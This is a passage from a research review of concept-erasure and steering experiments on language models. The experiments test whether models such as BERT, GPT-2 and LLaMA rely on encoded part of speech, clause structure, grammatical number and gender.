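| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

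Scrubbing part of speech raises LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Over four bytes of text, about the length of a short word, the probability the model assigns to the text falls from about 0.15 to 0.008. Context lowers this model's loss from 2.90 to 0.69, and scrubbing undoes 47% of that improvement, compared with 53% for the 13B model and 59% for the 30B model. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models rely more on part of speech, because scrubbing edits every layer and larger models have more layers (60 in the 30B model, against 32 in the 7B model).

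Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They note that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect. Both erasers remove the linear information, so the gap between 1.73 and 3.24 must come from other damage that SAL does. LEACE could also do some of this damage, since even a small change at one layer can disrupt later layers.

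The Pythia results suggest that this happened. After scrubbing with LEACE, the 6.9B and 12B models had losses well above the baseline of 2.66, which is the loss of a predictor with no information about the context. The 160M model's loss was slightly above it. Missing information alone cannot explain a loss higher than the baseline. What remained in the hidden states must also have led the scrubbed models to give too much probability to the wrong words, probably because the later layers had never learned to handle states like these.

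For these three models, the rise in loss does not measure how much they used part of speech. The LLaMA models and Pythia 1.4B stayed below the baseline, so lost information could explain all of their rise, but the same malfunction may have caused some of it. The random control can't separate these two causes because it hardly affected most of the models. It shows only that the damage depends on which directions the eraser removes.

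### Syntax in new combinations

Part of speech is a broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues called for tests of narrower ones. Kumon and Yanaka ran such a test on compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar words and structures. They trained a small model from scratch, with three encoder and three decoder layers, because a model trained on ordinary text would already have seen the structures meant to be new. One version translated English into Japanese, and another turned English sentences into logical formulas, a task called semantic parsing.

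In the 80,000 training sentences, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". The researchers tested the models on phrases that modified an indirect object ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or a subject ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected output exactly.

Both versions were almost perfect on familiar structures. On modified indirect objects, the translation model scored 47.0% and the parsing model 55.3%. On modified subjects, they scored 0.0% and 0.1%. Kumon and Yanaka then searched each model for a subnetwork, a subset of its weights that does better when the others are set to zero. For indirect objects, they found subnetworks that scored 91.4% in translation and 91.2% in parsing. For subjects, the best scores were 57.0% and 12.4%. The search used examples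 of the new structures, so these scores show what the trained weights can support rather than how the whole model performs unaided.

Concept scrubbing showed that the subnetworks depended on syntax. Erasing all information about constituency (where phrases begin and end) reduced their accuracy to almost zero. Erasing all dependency labels had the same effect in parsing, but the subnetworks kept some of their accuracy in translation.

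Next, the researchers erased constituency information only for modified indirect objects. They reasoned that a model that builds its answer from the sentence's structure should then fail completely on sentences with such phrases. The subnetworks got worse, but by much less than when all constituency information was erased. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that part of the solution is non-compositional and does not depend on syntactic structure.

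The evidence for a solution that is not fully compositional is good, but "non-syntactic" may be too strong. Whatever method survived the narrow erasure failed when the researchers removed all constituency information, so it still seems to need some information about phrases. A model could perhaps use the remaining phrase boundaries to work out which noun the prepositional phrase modifies. The accuracy that remained in translation after dependency labels were scrubbed is more direct evidence of a method that needs no syntax, but scrubbing removed dependency labels less completely than any other concept. In one setting, a new probe still labeled every word correctly in 9.7% of sentences. In almost every other setting this figure was 0%, though a probe that mislabels just one word in each sentence also scores 0%.

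Kumon and Yanaka also checked scrubbing for side effects by training a linear classifier to translate content words one at a time, which requires no syntax. At worst, scrubbing lowered the classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2%, so damage to information about individual words cannot explain why the subnetworks collapsed.

Two further experiments suggest how the mixture of methods arose. The researchers first repeated the erasure at different points in training. In translation, the model's accuracy without syntactic information changed little after the first 200 of 500 passes through the data, while the intact subnetwork kept improving. The model seems to have learned the non-compositional method early and the syntactic one gradually. The researchers also added training sentences in which relative clauses modified indirect objects. These sentences raised the whole model's accuracy on the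 new structure by about 40 points. Most of that gain disappeared when the relevant syntactic information was erased, so the added sentences had led the model to rely more on syntax.

Erasure can also help. Erasing constituency information about modified direct objects improved accuracy on subjects, especially in parsing. The training data had modifiers only on direct objects, and the model had apparently learned that pattern too rigidly.

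### Removing parts of the model instead

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) removed components of a model instead of a concept. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads, the units within its layers that each control which earlier tokens the model draws on. For each of five linguistic concepts, they removed the 96 heads most useful for predicting that concept and measured next-word loss. The loss rose from 3.42 to 7.21 for part of speech and to 7.17 for constituents. Removing 96 random heads raised it to 6.94, an increase over 90% as large as either of the other two.

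Like Elazar and colleagues, Li and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not reflect a concept's importance. However, Li and colleagues' rankings of five concepts by probe accuracy and by importance are not very different. Part of speech ranks first by probe accuracy and third by importance, while the other four concepts stay in the same order. Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of 32 models is stronger evidence that probe accuracy is a poor guide to behavior.

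A test that removes a component can also miss information that reaches the output by another route. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They gave the model sentence beginnings such as "The woman by the window is" and compared the probabilities of "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. On their scale, 1 means the model weights the two adjectives as if "woman" were the only noun, and 0 means it weights them as if "window" were.

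The average score was 0.94 in the unedited model. When Timkey and Linzen forced the four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, it fell to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. Random sets of four other heads had a larger effect on this score in 12.32% of simulations, which is too often to conclude that the subject heads are special. On a second measure, which used the model's predictions for its whole vocabulary, the random sets had a larger effect in 3.46% of simulations. The test used only 48 sentences, but redundancy could plausibly explain the results, since the model can do without these four heads if others also carry information about the subject. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-2 uses syntax at all. Erasing the concept from the hidden states would also remove what the other heads had contributed.

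*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) switched off one component at a time in an experiment on changing the syntactic form of sentences. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately, contributed more to success than the attention heads did, so attention heads may not be the most important components to study.

There is evidence that syntax can be erased from much larger models, but less evidence about how this affects word prediction. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "You could neatly arrange the items" and "We should fairly distribute the tasks". They then projected this average out of the hidden states of another sentence with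 that sequence.

A linear classifier's best accuracy at identifying the sequence fell from 0.85 to 0.10, whereas projecting out the average for a random sequence lowered it only to 0.81. Meaning was fairly well preserved. The share of sentences whose paraphrase was among the three closest matches rose from 0.85 to 0.90, although by a different measure of similarity paraphrases became less alike. These results show that DeepSeek-V3 encodes syntax in a form partly separable from meaning, but Acevedo and colleagues did not edit the model while it was generating text, so they did not test whether it uses that encoding to choose words.

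## Does verb agreement depend on encoded number and clause structure?

Verb agreement depends on both encoded number and clause structure, at least in BERT. BERT uses a linear encoding of the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are". This encoding matters mainly at the subject noun in the early layers and at the verb in the last layers. Reversing the encoding makes BERT choose the wrong verb most of the time. BERT also uses information about where clauses begin and end, but editing it has smaller effects. Studies from 2026 found directions that control verb number in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

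### Why agreement became the standard test

In an agreement test, an experimenter gives a model the words "The key to the cabinets" and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are". The right answer depends only on the grammatical number of the subject, which the experimenter knows.

The noun closest to the verb can still mislead the model. Linguists call a noun like "cabinets", which differs in number from the subject, an attractor. People also sometimes make the verb agree with an attractor, as *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) describes. According to *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), people and language models generally make more errors as attractors are added. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) says that agreement became an important benchmark because earlier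 language models struggled with it. Newer models handle simple cases well, but *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that they still have trouble with complex sentences that are also hard for people.

The task also suits erasure experiments because a model cannot solve it without information about number, as Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. A model that does well must therefore use number, and the experiment only has to show where and in what form. The results are also easier to interpret than those for general word prediction. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, an edit that merely destroys information should push accuracy toward 50%. Accuracy far below 50% suggests that the edit has given the model the wrong grammatical number, which general damage is unlikely to do.

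### Where BERT uses number

Lasri and colleagues masked the verb in sentences from Wikipedia, then used INLP to erase number from BERT's representation of either the subject noun or the masked verb, one layer at a time. This table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from erasing number at selected layers. Layer 0 is the word vectors, before BERT has processed any context.

| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the masked verb |
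|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing as many random directions lowered the score by at most one point, except at layer 0, where it fell six points at the noun and three at the verb. BERT therefore relies on number at the noun in the early layers and at the verb in the last ones. Probes could read number from the noun almost perfectly at every layer, so from layer 9 onward the noun's hidden state contains number information that BERT no longer relies on there.

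At layers 7 and 8, erasing number at either position has little effect on agreement, so the information must by then be available in more than one place. Lasri and colleagues tested how it reaches the verb by blocking attention to the noun over a range of layers. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they blocked only the masked verb's attention, and by up to about 40 points when they blocked every token's attention, with the largest drop when the block covered layers 2 to 8. Much of the information therefore seems to reach the verb through other tokens.

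BERT also encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. An eraser fitted to verbs did not harm agreement when applied to the subject noun, nor did an eraser fitted to nouns when applied to the masked verb. This is a stricter control than removing random directions, because these erasers remove directions that encode number in the other kind of word.

Probing alone would not have revealed the difference. When Lasri and colleagues trained one probe on nouns and verbs together, it recovered number perfectly from both, but the eraser fitted to this mixture had little effect at the masked verb. The probe separated singular from plural in a way that worked for both word classes, but BERT was relying on something else at the verb.

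### Reversing the subject's number

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried to make BERT treat singular subjects as plural and plural subjects as singular. They used INLP to find up to eight directions b₁, b₂, … that separate the two kinds of subject, and then edited each hidden state as follows:

h′ = h − α Σ λ_j b_j,

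where λ_j is how far h extends along b_j. Setting α to 1 erases number, as in an ordinary INLP experiment. Setting it to 2 reverses each λ_j, which produces a mirror image of the original state. The main results use α = 5 and eight directions. This turns each λ_j into −4λ_j, so the edited state lies four times as far along each direction as the original, on the opposite side.

The test sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". When Hao and Linzen edited every token at layer 8, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. Damage alone would be unlikely to produce so many wrong answers. Editing only the subject there lowered accuracy to 57.5%, which agrees with Lasri and colleagues' evidence that information about number has spread beyond the noun by layer 8.

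How far information about the subject's number spreads to other words depends on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" indicates that the main verb should be singular. For sentences like this, editing only the subject's representation at any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is also singular, and editing only the subject's representation had no effect.

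Editing both the subject and the verb inside the clause had no effect either. Hao and Linzen conclude that an extra cue makes BERT spread number across more positions. Alternatively, the edit may not have reversed the number of "admires", since they had fitted their directions to subject nouns and Lasri and colleagues had found that BERT encodes number differently in verbs.

A similar mismatch explains why directions fitted to subject nouns had no effect in the last layers (10 to 12), even when Hao and Linzen edited every token. When they fitted new directions to the main verb's position and edited the masked verb at layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6%. If they had stopped at the first result, they might have concluded that BERT no longer used a linear encoding of number in these layers.

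They obtained similar results with 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting weights. To check for side effects, they also applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted these words as well as before, whereas the same edit along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8. This is good evidence that the edit is selective, though the comparison may exaggerate how selective it is. The edit moves a hidden state in proportion to how far it already extends along the chosen directions. The hidden state of a word with no grammatical number may extend little along the number directions, so the edit would hardly move it.

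Hao and Linzen's results show that a few directions in BERT's hidden states are enough to control its choice of verb. Their conclusion that the linear encoding fully determines this choice is a little too strong. Milder edits had the same kind of effect, but smaller, so the near-total reversal depends partly on pushing the hidden states well past their mirror images.

### Moving a word into or out of a clause

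A sentence can contain several nouns, so to choose the right verb form, a model needs to identify which noun is the subject as well as whether it is singular or plural. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should agree with "skater". A model that treated the gap as part of the relative clause "the officers love" might make the verb agree with "officers" instead. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses clause boundaries to choose the verb's number.

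Their method, AlterRep, changes a concept to a chosen value. It has four steps:

1. Use INLP to find directions w₁, w₂, …, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside one. A positive value of h · w_i means "inside".
2. Split the hidden state h into its components along these directions and a remainder, h_N, which has no component along any of them.
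3. Make all the components positive to encode "inside", or all negative to encode "outside".
4. Multiply the components by a strength α, add them back to h_N, and run the remaining layers on the result.

The two edited states are

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |h · w_i| w_i (inside the clause)

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |h · w_i| w_i (outside the clause).

Erasure with INLP would stop at h_N. Suppose the hidden state has components of 0.5 and −0.2 along two INLP directions. INLP sets both to 0. With α = 4, AlterRep sets them to 2 and 0.8 for "inside" and to −2 and −0.8 for "outside". Because the directions are at right angles, changing one component does not affect the others, so every original INLP probe will give the chosen answer. This is not guaranteed for a new probe or for the rest of BERT.

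Ravfogel and colleagues found eight directions for each of five types of relative clause, using 4,800 generated sentences per type. To keep the probes from just learning particular words, they added sentences with nearly the same words but no relative clause. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs were in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode verb number.

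They then edited the masked verb in new sentences, one layer at a time, and measured the probability of the wrong verb as a share of the total probability of "is" and "are". If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, the results should follow three predictions:

- When the noun in the clause is an attractor, encoding the verb as inside the clause should raise the error probability, and encoding it as outside should lower it.
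- When the two nouns have the same number, or there is no relative clause, neither edit should matter.
- If BERT has a general concept of a relative clause, directions learned from one type of clause should also work on the others.

The results mostly matched. In sentences with attractors, encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the error probability by up to 14 points, with the largest effect at layer 7. Encoding it as outside lowered the error probability by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. The error probability was only 8% to begin with, which left little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered the error probability by up to 16 points.

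In up to 30% of these sentences, the edit changed BERT's preference to the correct verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* treats this kind of improvement as evidence that a model had misrepresented the property, which is one of Harding's conditions for representation. It is weaker evidence than the increase in errors from the opposite edit, because BERT originally got all of these sentences wrong, so any disturbance is likely to correct some of them.

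Neither edit had a significant effect on sentences without attractors or without relative clauses. The edits therefore did not simply make BERT worse at agreement or more likely to choose plural verbs. Edits along directions learned from other types of clause produced the same pattern with smaller effects, so BERT's encoding of clause boundaries seems to be partly shared across clause types and partly specific to each. Edits along ten sets of random directions sometimes changed the error probability slightly, but not in the predicted pattern.

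Although probes could detect clause boundaries with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the word vectors, the edits had the predicted effects only in BERT's middle layers, 5 to 8. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, they worked at layers 12 to 17. Results were weaker in smaller versions of BERT, where the edits caused some increase in errors but no matching decrease. The smallest version, with two layers, showed no such effect.

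Clause boundaries matter in the layers where BERT stops depending on number at the noun and just before it starts depending on number at the verb. BERT may use the boundaries to determine which noun's number reaches the verb, although none of these experiments tested this directly by editing both concepts together. The effect is modest. Even at layer 7, BERT usually preferred the right verb, so it probably has other information about which noun is the subject.

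Ravfogel and colleagues set the strength of the edit, α, to 4 and found similar patterns at other strengths. But at α = 8, and to a lesser extent at 6, errors also rose in the control sentences. They suggest that the edited states may have differed too much from those BERT normally produces.

### Choosing between two readings

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) edited a whole sentence's structure instead of a single boundary. They used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing verb should be "were" if its subject is "the boy and the dog", and "was" if its subject is only "the dog". "Boy" and "dog" are both singular, so a model cannot choose the right verb for each reading by copying the number of the nearest noun.

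The edit relied on probes that predict a sentence's syntax tree from its hidden states. One type predicts the distance between each pair of words in the tree, and another predicts each word's depth. Tucker and colleagues measured the error between the probe's prediction and the tree for one of the two readings. They then repeatedly adjusted the hidden states to reduce this error, leaving the probe unchanged. Finally, they ran the adjusted states through the remaining layers of a large version of BERT.

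With a nonlinear distance probe, the tree for the plural reading made plural verbs significantly more likely at layers 6 to 14, among others. At layers 4 to 21, it also raised their probability more than the tree for the singular reading did. A second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", gave similar results. The tree in which "the vet" is what the dog scratched made words like "she" more likely, while the other tree made adverbs like "immediately" more likely.

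Edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe also predicted syntax well. Edits with the linear distance probe worked, but less well than edits with the nonlinear probes. A nonlinear probe allows a wider range of edits, so some of its advantage could come from changes that affect BERT's output without matching BERT's own encoding of syntax. Comparing two trees for the same sentence reduces this concern, because only the target structure differed.

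The edits had small and inconsistent effects in a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. The questions included "Who was desperate?" after "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge". Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use syntax, but acknowledge that the result does not prove it. The two models were tested on different sentences and tasks, so the extra training may not explain the contrast between them.

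### Number in larger models

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for the directions that control verb agreement in six models that predict the next word. The method selects directions along which the hidden states vary a lot and to which the choice of verb is sensitive. In every model, a single direction in a late layer was enough to control agreement.

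Schiffman used prompts such as "The key to the cabinets", in which the attractor always had the opposite number from the subject. The scores below give the probability that the model favors plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Model | No edit | Direction removed | Direction reversed | Only this direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
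| GPT-2 Small | 0.911 | 0.241 | 0.038 | 0.994 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.934 | 0.217 | 0.023 | 0.997 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.921 | 0.244 | 0.021 | 0.975 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.808 | 0.209 | 0.092 | 0.918 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.886 | 0.102 | 0.035 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.890 | 0.213 | 0.076 | 0.949 |

Removing the direction lowered the scores well below chance, whereas erasing all information about number should have brought them to about 0.5. The attractors probably explain this. If the remaining directions still carry the attractor's number, the model will tend to choose the wrong verb, because the attractor never matches the subject in these prompts. This would also explain why keeping only that direction gave higher scores than the unedited models.

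Since the direction comes from a late layer, it may encode the number of the upcoming verb rather than the subject noun. It is not specific to the verbs Schiffman used to find it ("is", "are", "was" and "were"). When the models wrote longer passages with the direction reversed, they also made mistakes with other verbs, such as "artificial intelligence have". The direction that the output step uses to separate singular from plural verbs was a poorer match, since keeping it preserved agreement but removing it did not destroy agreement.

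Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, started from the subject noun instead. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. They studied the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) in detail, then looked for number features in the word vectors of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

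In Pythia, the features that mattered for agreement appeared only on the subject noun, the token right after it and the last token before the verb. As in BERT, some of the information about number went through an intermediate token. Raising one feature on the last token of prompts like "The man that the dog sees" strongly favored plural verbs. But when Pythia ran normally, that feature's value followed the number of "dog", so the model was not using it to make the verb agree with "man". Editing a direction can therefore control the choice of verb even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction to make the choice.

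Almost all the number features in the three models' word vectors marked plural nouns, so Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models treat singular as the default. To test a feature, they changed its value on a noun to the value it has in the matching sentence of the other number. In prompts with a relative clause, lowering Gemma's main plural feature on plural nouns closed 56% of the gap in verb preference between plural and singular sentences, while raising it on singular nouns closed only 26%. Pythia showed a similar asymmetry, but in Llama lowering the feature closed 46% of the gap and raising it closed 69%.

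If singular is the default, deleting a plural feature makes a noun singular instead of leaving it without number. Even if an eraser moves singular and plural nouns to the same point, later layers might treat that point as singular. Accuracy would still fall to 50% on a balanced test, but only because the model predicted "is" every time.

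## Does model behavior depend on encoded gender?

Erasing or altering encoded gender changes what models do. Experiments show that classifiers trained on a model's hidden states use gender, and that the language model itself uses it when choosing words or making decisions. Whether grammatical gender, as in Spanish *el* and *la*, works the same way as the gender of people remains open, because the main experiment changed both at once.

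The studies also found that gender is hard to remove without side effects. Edits that reduced gender bias also made models less accurate at identifying professions, damaged their knowledge that "woman" goes with "she" and similar facts, or changed decisions that had little to do with gender. Nearly all of these studies use only two gender labels, male and female.

### Classifiers trained on hidden states

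In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues used short biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. They ran these through BERT and kept the last layer's hidden state for the special token at the start of the input, which is often used to summarize the whole text. A linear classifier then predicted the profession from this vector.

Bias is measured for each profession as the gap between the classifier's true positive rates for women and men. For nurses, the true positive rate is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. If it recognizes 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, the gap is 0.20. The overall score is the square root of the average squared gap across professions, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

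| | Profession accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasing gender more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by only two points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. LEACE removed only one direction, so general damage to the representations is unlikely to explain these changes. The classifier must have been using gender or something closely correlated with it.

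Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors restored about two-thirds of the gap that erasure had removed. The paper is ambiguous about which vectors the first classifier was trained on, but the contrast with refitting suggests it was the original ones. Because the refitted classifier has new weights, its results are weak evidence about what the first one used. They do show that a classifier using the erased vectors can still treat men and women in the same profession differently.

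This is possible because LEACE equalizes the average vectors of all men and all women, not the averages within each profession. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. The first coordinate of each vector is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and the second is +1 for women and −1 for men. The first coordinate averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. To remove this difference, LEACE subtracts 0.6 from every woman's first coordinate and adds 0.6 to every man's. It also sets the second coordinate to 0.

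| | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Male nurse | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

Both averages are now (0, 0), but female nurses are closer to the surgeons than male nurses are. With some noise in the vectors, a profession classifier would miss more of the female nurses. In this example, the erasure created the difference because gender and profession were correlated. Real biographies could also contain gendered details that matter within one profession but cancel out across the dataset. The refit result is consistent with either explanation.

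As with INLP, nonlinear information about gender can survive LEACE. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a probe could still recover gender from a set of word vectors with 96.3% accuracy. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, therefore tried a nonlinear eraser on the biographies and trained small neural networks on its output. The gap fell from 0.164 to 0.091, but profession accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 70.2%. Two older nonlinear erasers reduced the gap further, to 0.082 and 0.056, but lowered accuracy to 55.4% and 51.2%.

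After Saillenfest's erasure, new gender probes did no better than guessing the more common label, but they probably missed some remaining information about gender. If the vectors had contained none, any classifier would have assigned each profession to men and women at the same rate. A measure of the difference between these rates fell only from 0.572 to 0.391.

### Pronouns and the language model's own use of gender

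The biography experiments test the profession classifier, not BERT. The classifier may use information that BERT doesn't use to predict words, or ignore information that BERT does use.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a language model's use of gender with an early form of activation patching. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". In one example, the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

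To find out which neurons carried the effect, Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the prompt but gave selected neurons the values they have when the prompt contains "man". The indirect effect of those neurons is

(ratio for "nurse" with the neurons changed) / (ratio for "nurse") − 1.

Over 2,873 prompts covering 169 professions, the total effect averaged 112 in GPT-2 Small and 0.12 in a version with random weights. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them. The neurons acted mostly in combination, and their separate effects added up to only 4.0, so testing them one at a time would have missed nearly all of the influence.

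More than half of these neurons were in the word vectors or the first layer, which makes the result less informative about gender. Setting the word vector for "nurse" to the values for "man" nearly replaces the word itself, which removes the profession as well as changing the gender. The experiment shows where the information that determines the pronoun enters the model, but not that the model encodes gender separately from the rest of the word's meaning.

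Vig and colleagues also tested attention heads, using prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" implies the farmer. The researchers replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with those from the same prompt ending in "he". Changing ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, mostly in the middle layers, matched the effect of changing all 144. Results for BERT and other masked models were mixed and depended on how the researchers scored continuations of several words.

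### Stereotypes and facts

A model follows a stereotype when it continues "the nurse" with "she", but uses the meaning of the word when it continues "the woman" with "she". In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested whether models handle the two cases separately. They identified the neurons in Llama-3.1 8B that contributed most to stereotyped predictions of gender and set the top 50 to zero.

After the edit, the average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%. Most of the lost probability went to neutral answers such as "person" rather than to the opposite gender. But on factual prompts, the probability of the correct answer also fell, from 91% to 80%. The correct answer had been the most probable one on every factual prompt before the edit, but was the most probable on only about 90% of them afterward.

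Veloso and Schütze found a similar overlap in OLMo-7B. They also looked for the smallest set of connections that reproduced most of a model's behavior on each task. In Llama, the set they found for stereotyped predictions worked just as well for inferring gender from a pronoun. The neuron edit would have appeared successful if it had been tested only on stereotypes. However, stereotyped and factual gender could still lie along different directions in the same neurons.

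### Gender in translation

Translation offers a test in which the right answer depends on a pronoun rather than a stereotype. In "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because she helped clean the room", the pronoun determines whether "the housekeeper" should be masculine or feminine in Italian. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied three translation models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in this pronoun, and included only pairs that each model had translated correctly.

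For each model, the researchers ranked the attention heads by how strongly each one attended to "he" or "she" as the model produced the gendered article. They then switched off up to 20 of the top heads and, as a control, the same number of random heads. Switching off the top heads disrupted feminine forms but left masculine ones largely unaffected.

This does not show that the models ignore "he", because a model that loses the information from "he" can still produce the right form by defaulting to the masculine. When "they" replaced the pronoun, the three models chose masculine forms 69 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the model and language. Manna and colleagues likewise conclude that the models need a feminine cue to override a masculine default. An experimenter who tested only masculine sentences would wrongly conclude that these heads did not matter. Solinsky and Pakhomov's evidence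 that some models default to the singular raises the same problem for number.

Edits at the output step have a larger effect, but they reveal less about how the model uses gender earlier in its computation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared four ways of changing the encoded gender in Llama-2 7B just before that step. Afterward, words of the new gender were more probable than words of the original gender in 81 to 99 percent of cases. But as with determiners in BERT's last layer, the edit may simply make particular words more probable.

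### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names and pronouns that signaled race and gender. With simple prompts that warned against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of women and Black candidates.

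Karvonen and Marks then edited four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They found a gender direction u from the difference between the average hidden states for male and female candidates in a separate set of artificial scenarios, and a race direction in the same way. For each direction, the edit was

h′ = h − (h · u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. This resembles mean projection, but it moves each hidden state to the midpoint instead of to zero. The researchers applied it to every token at every layer. Setting the components to zero instead had severely damaged the Gemma-3 models in early trials.

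The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to under 2.5 points in every case and usually to under 1 point. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point in two models, by 1.1 points in Gemma-3 27B, and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B.

This is good evidence that encoded demographic information affected the decisions, especially since directions from artificial scenarios worked on real résumés. It is weaker evidence about gender, because the researchers edited race and gender together. The edit also changed more than the bias. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but raising one group's rate to match the other's would raise the average by only half the gap. Even the largest gaps, about 15 points with some prompts, could account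 for a rise of only about 7.5 points.

### Grammatical gender

Every Spanish noun has a grammatical gender, and articles and many adjectives must agree with it. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues changed the gender of nouns in real sentences instead of erasing it from hidden states. Their software turned *El programador talentoso* ("the talented programmer") into *La programadora talentosa* and left unrelated words unchanged. In other sentences, it changed nouns from singular to plural or the reverse. A native speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled rewrites correct.

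The rewritten sentences showed that ordinary probes overestimate how well models encode grammatical gender. Probes that predicted a noun's gender from a summary vector for the whole sentence were over 90% accurate on the original text, but about 60% accurate when the test set included the rewritten sentences. The probes had apparently relied on context, such as a mention of giving birth. That context usually appears with a feminine noun, but it stays the same when the software replaces *mujer* ("woman") with *hombre* ("man").

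Amini and colleagues also tested whether gender affects a model's predictions. They masked an article, adjective or noun and compared the predictions of a multilingual version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, for the original and rewritten sentences. They then tried to reproduce the change by adding a single vector, the average difference between masculine and feminine versions, to the original hidden state. For gender, this removed about 86% of the divergence between the two sets of predictions for articles, 61% for adjectives and 59% for nouns. For number, the figures were 70%, 56% and 56%. A single direction therefore accounts for much of each concept's effect, which fits the evidence on number in BERT and later models.

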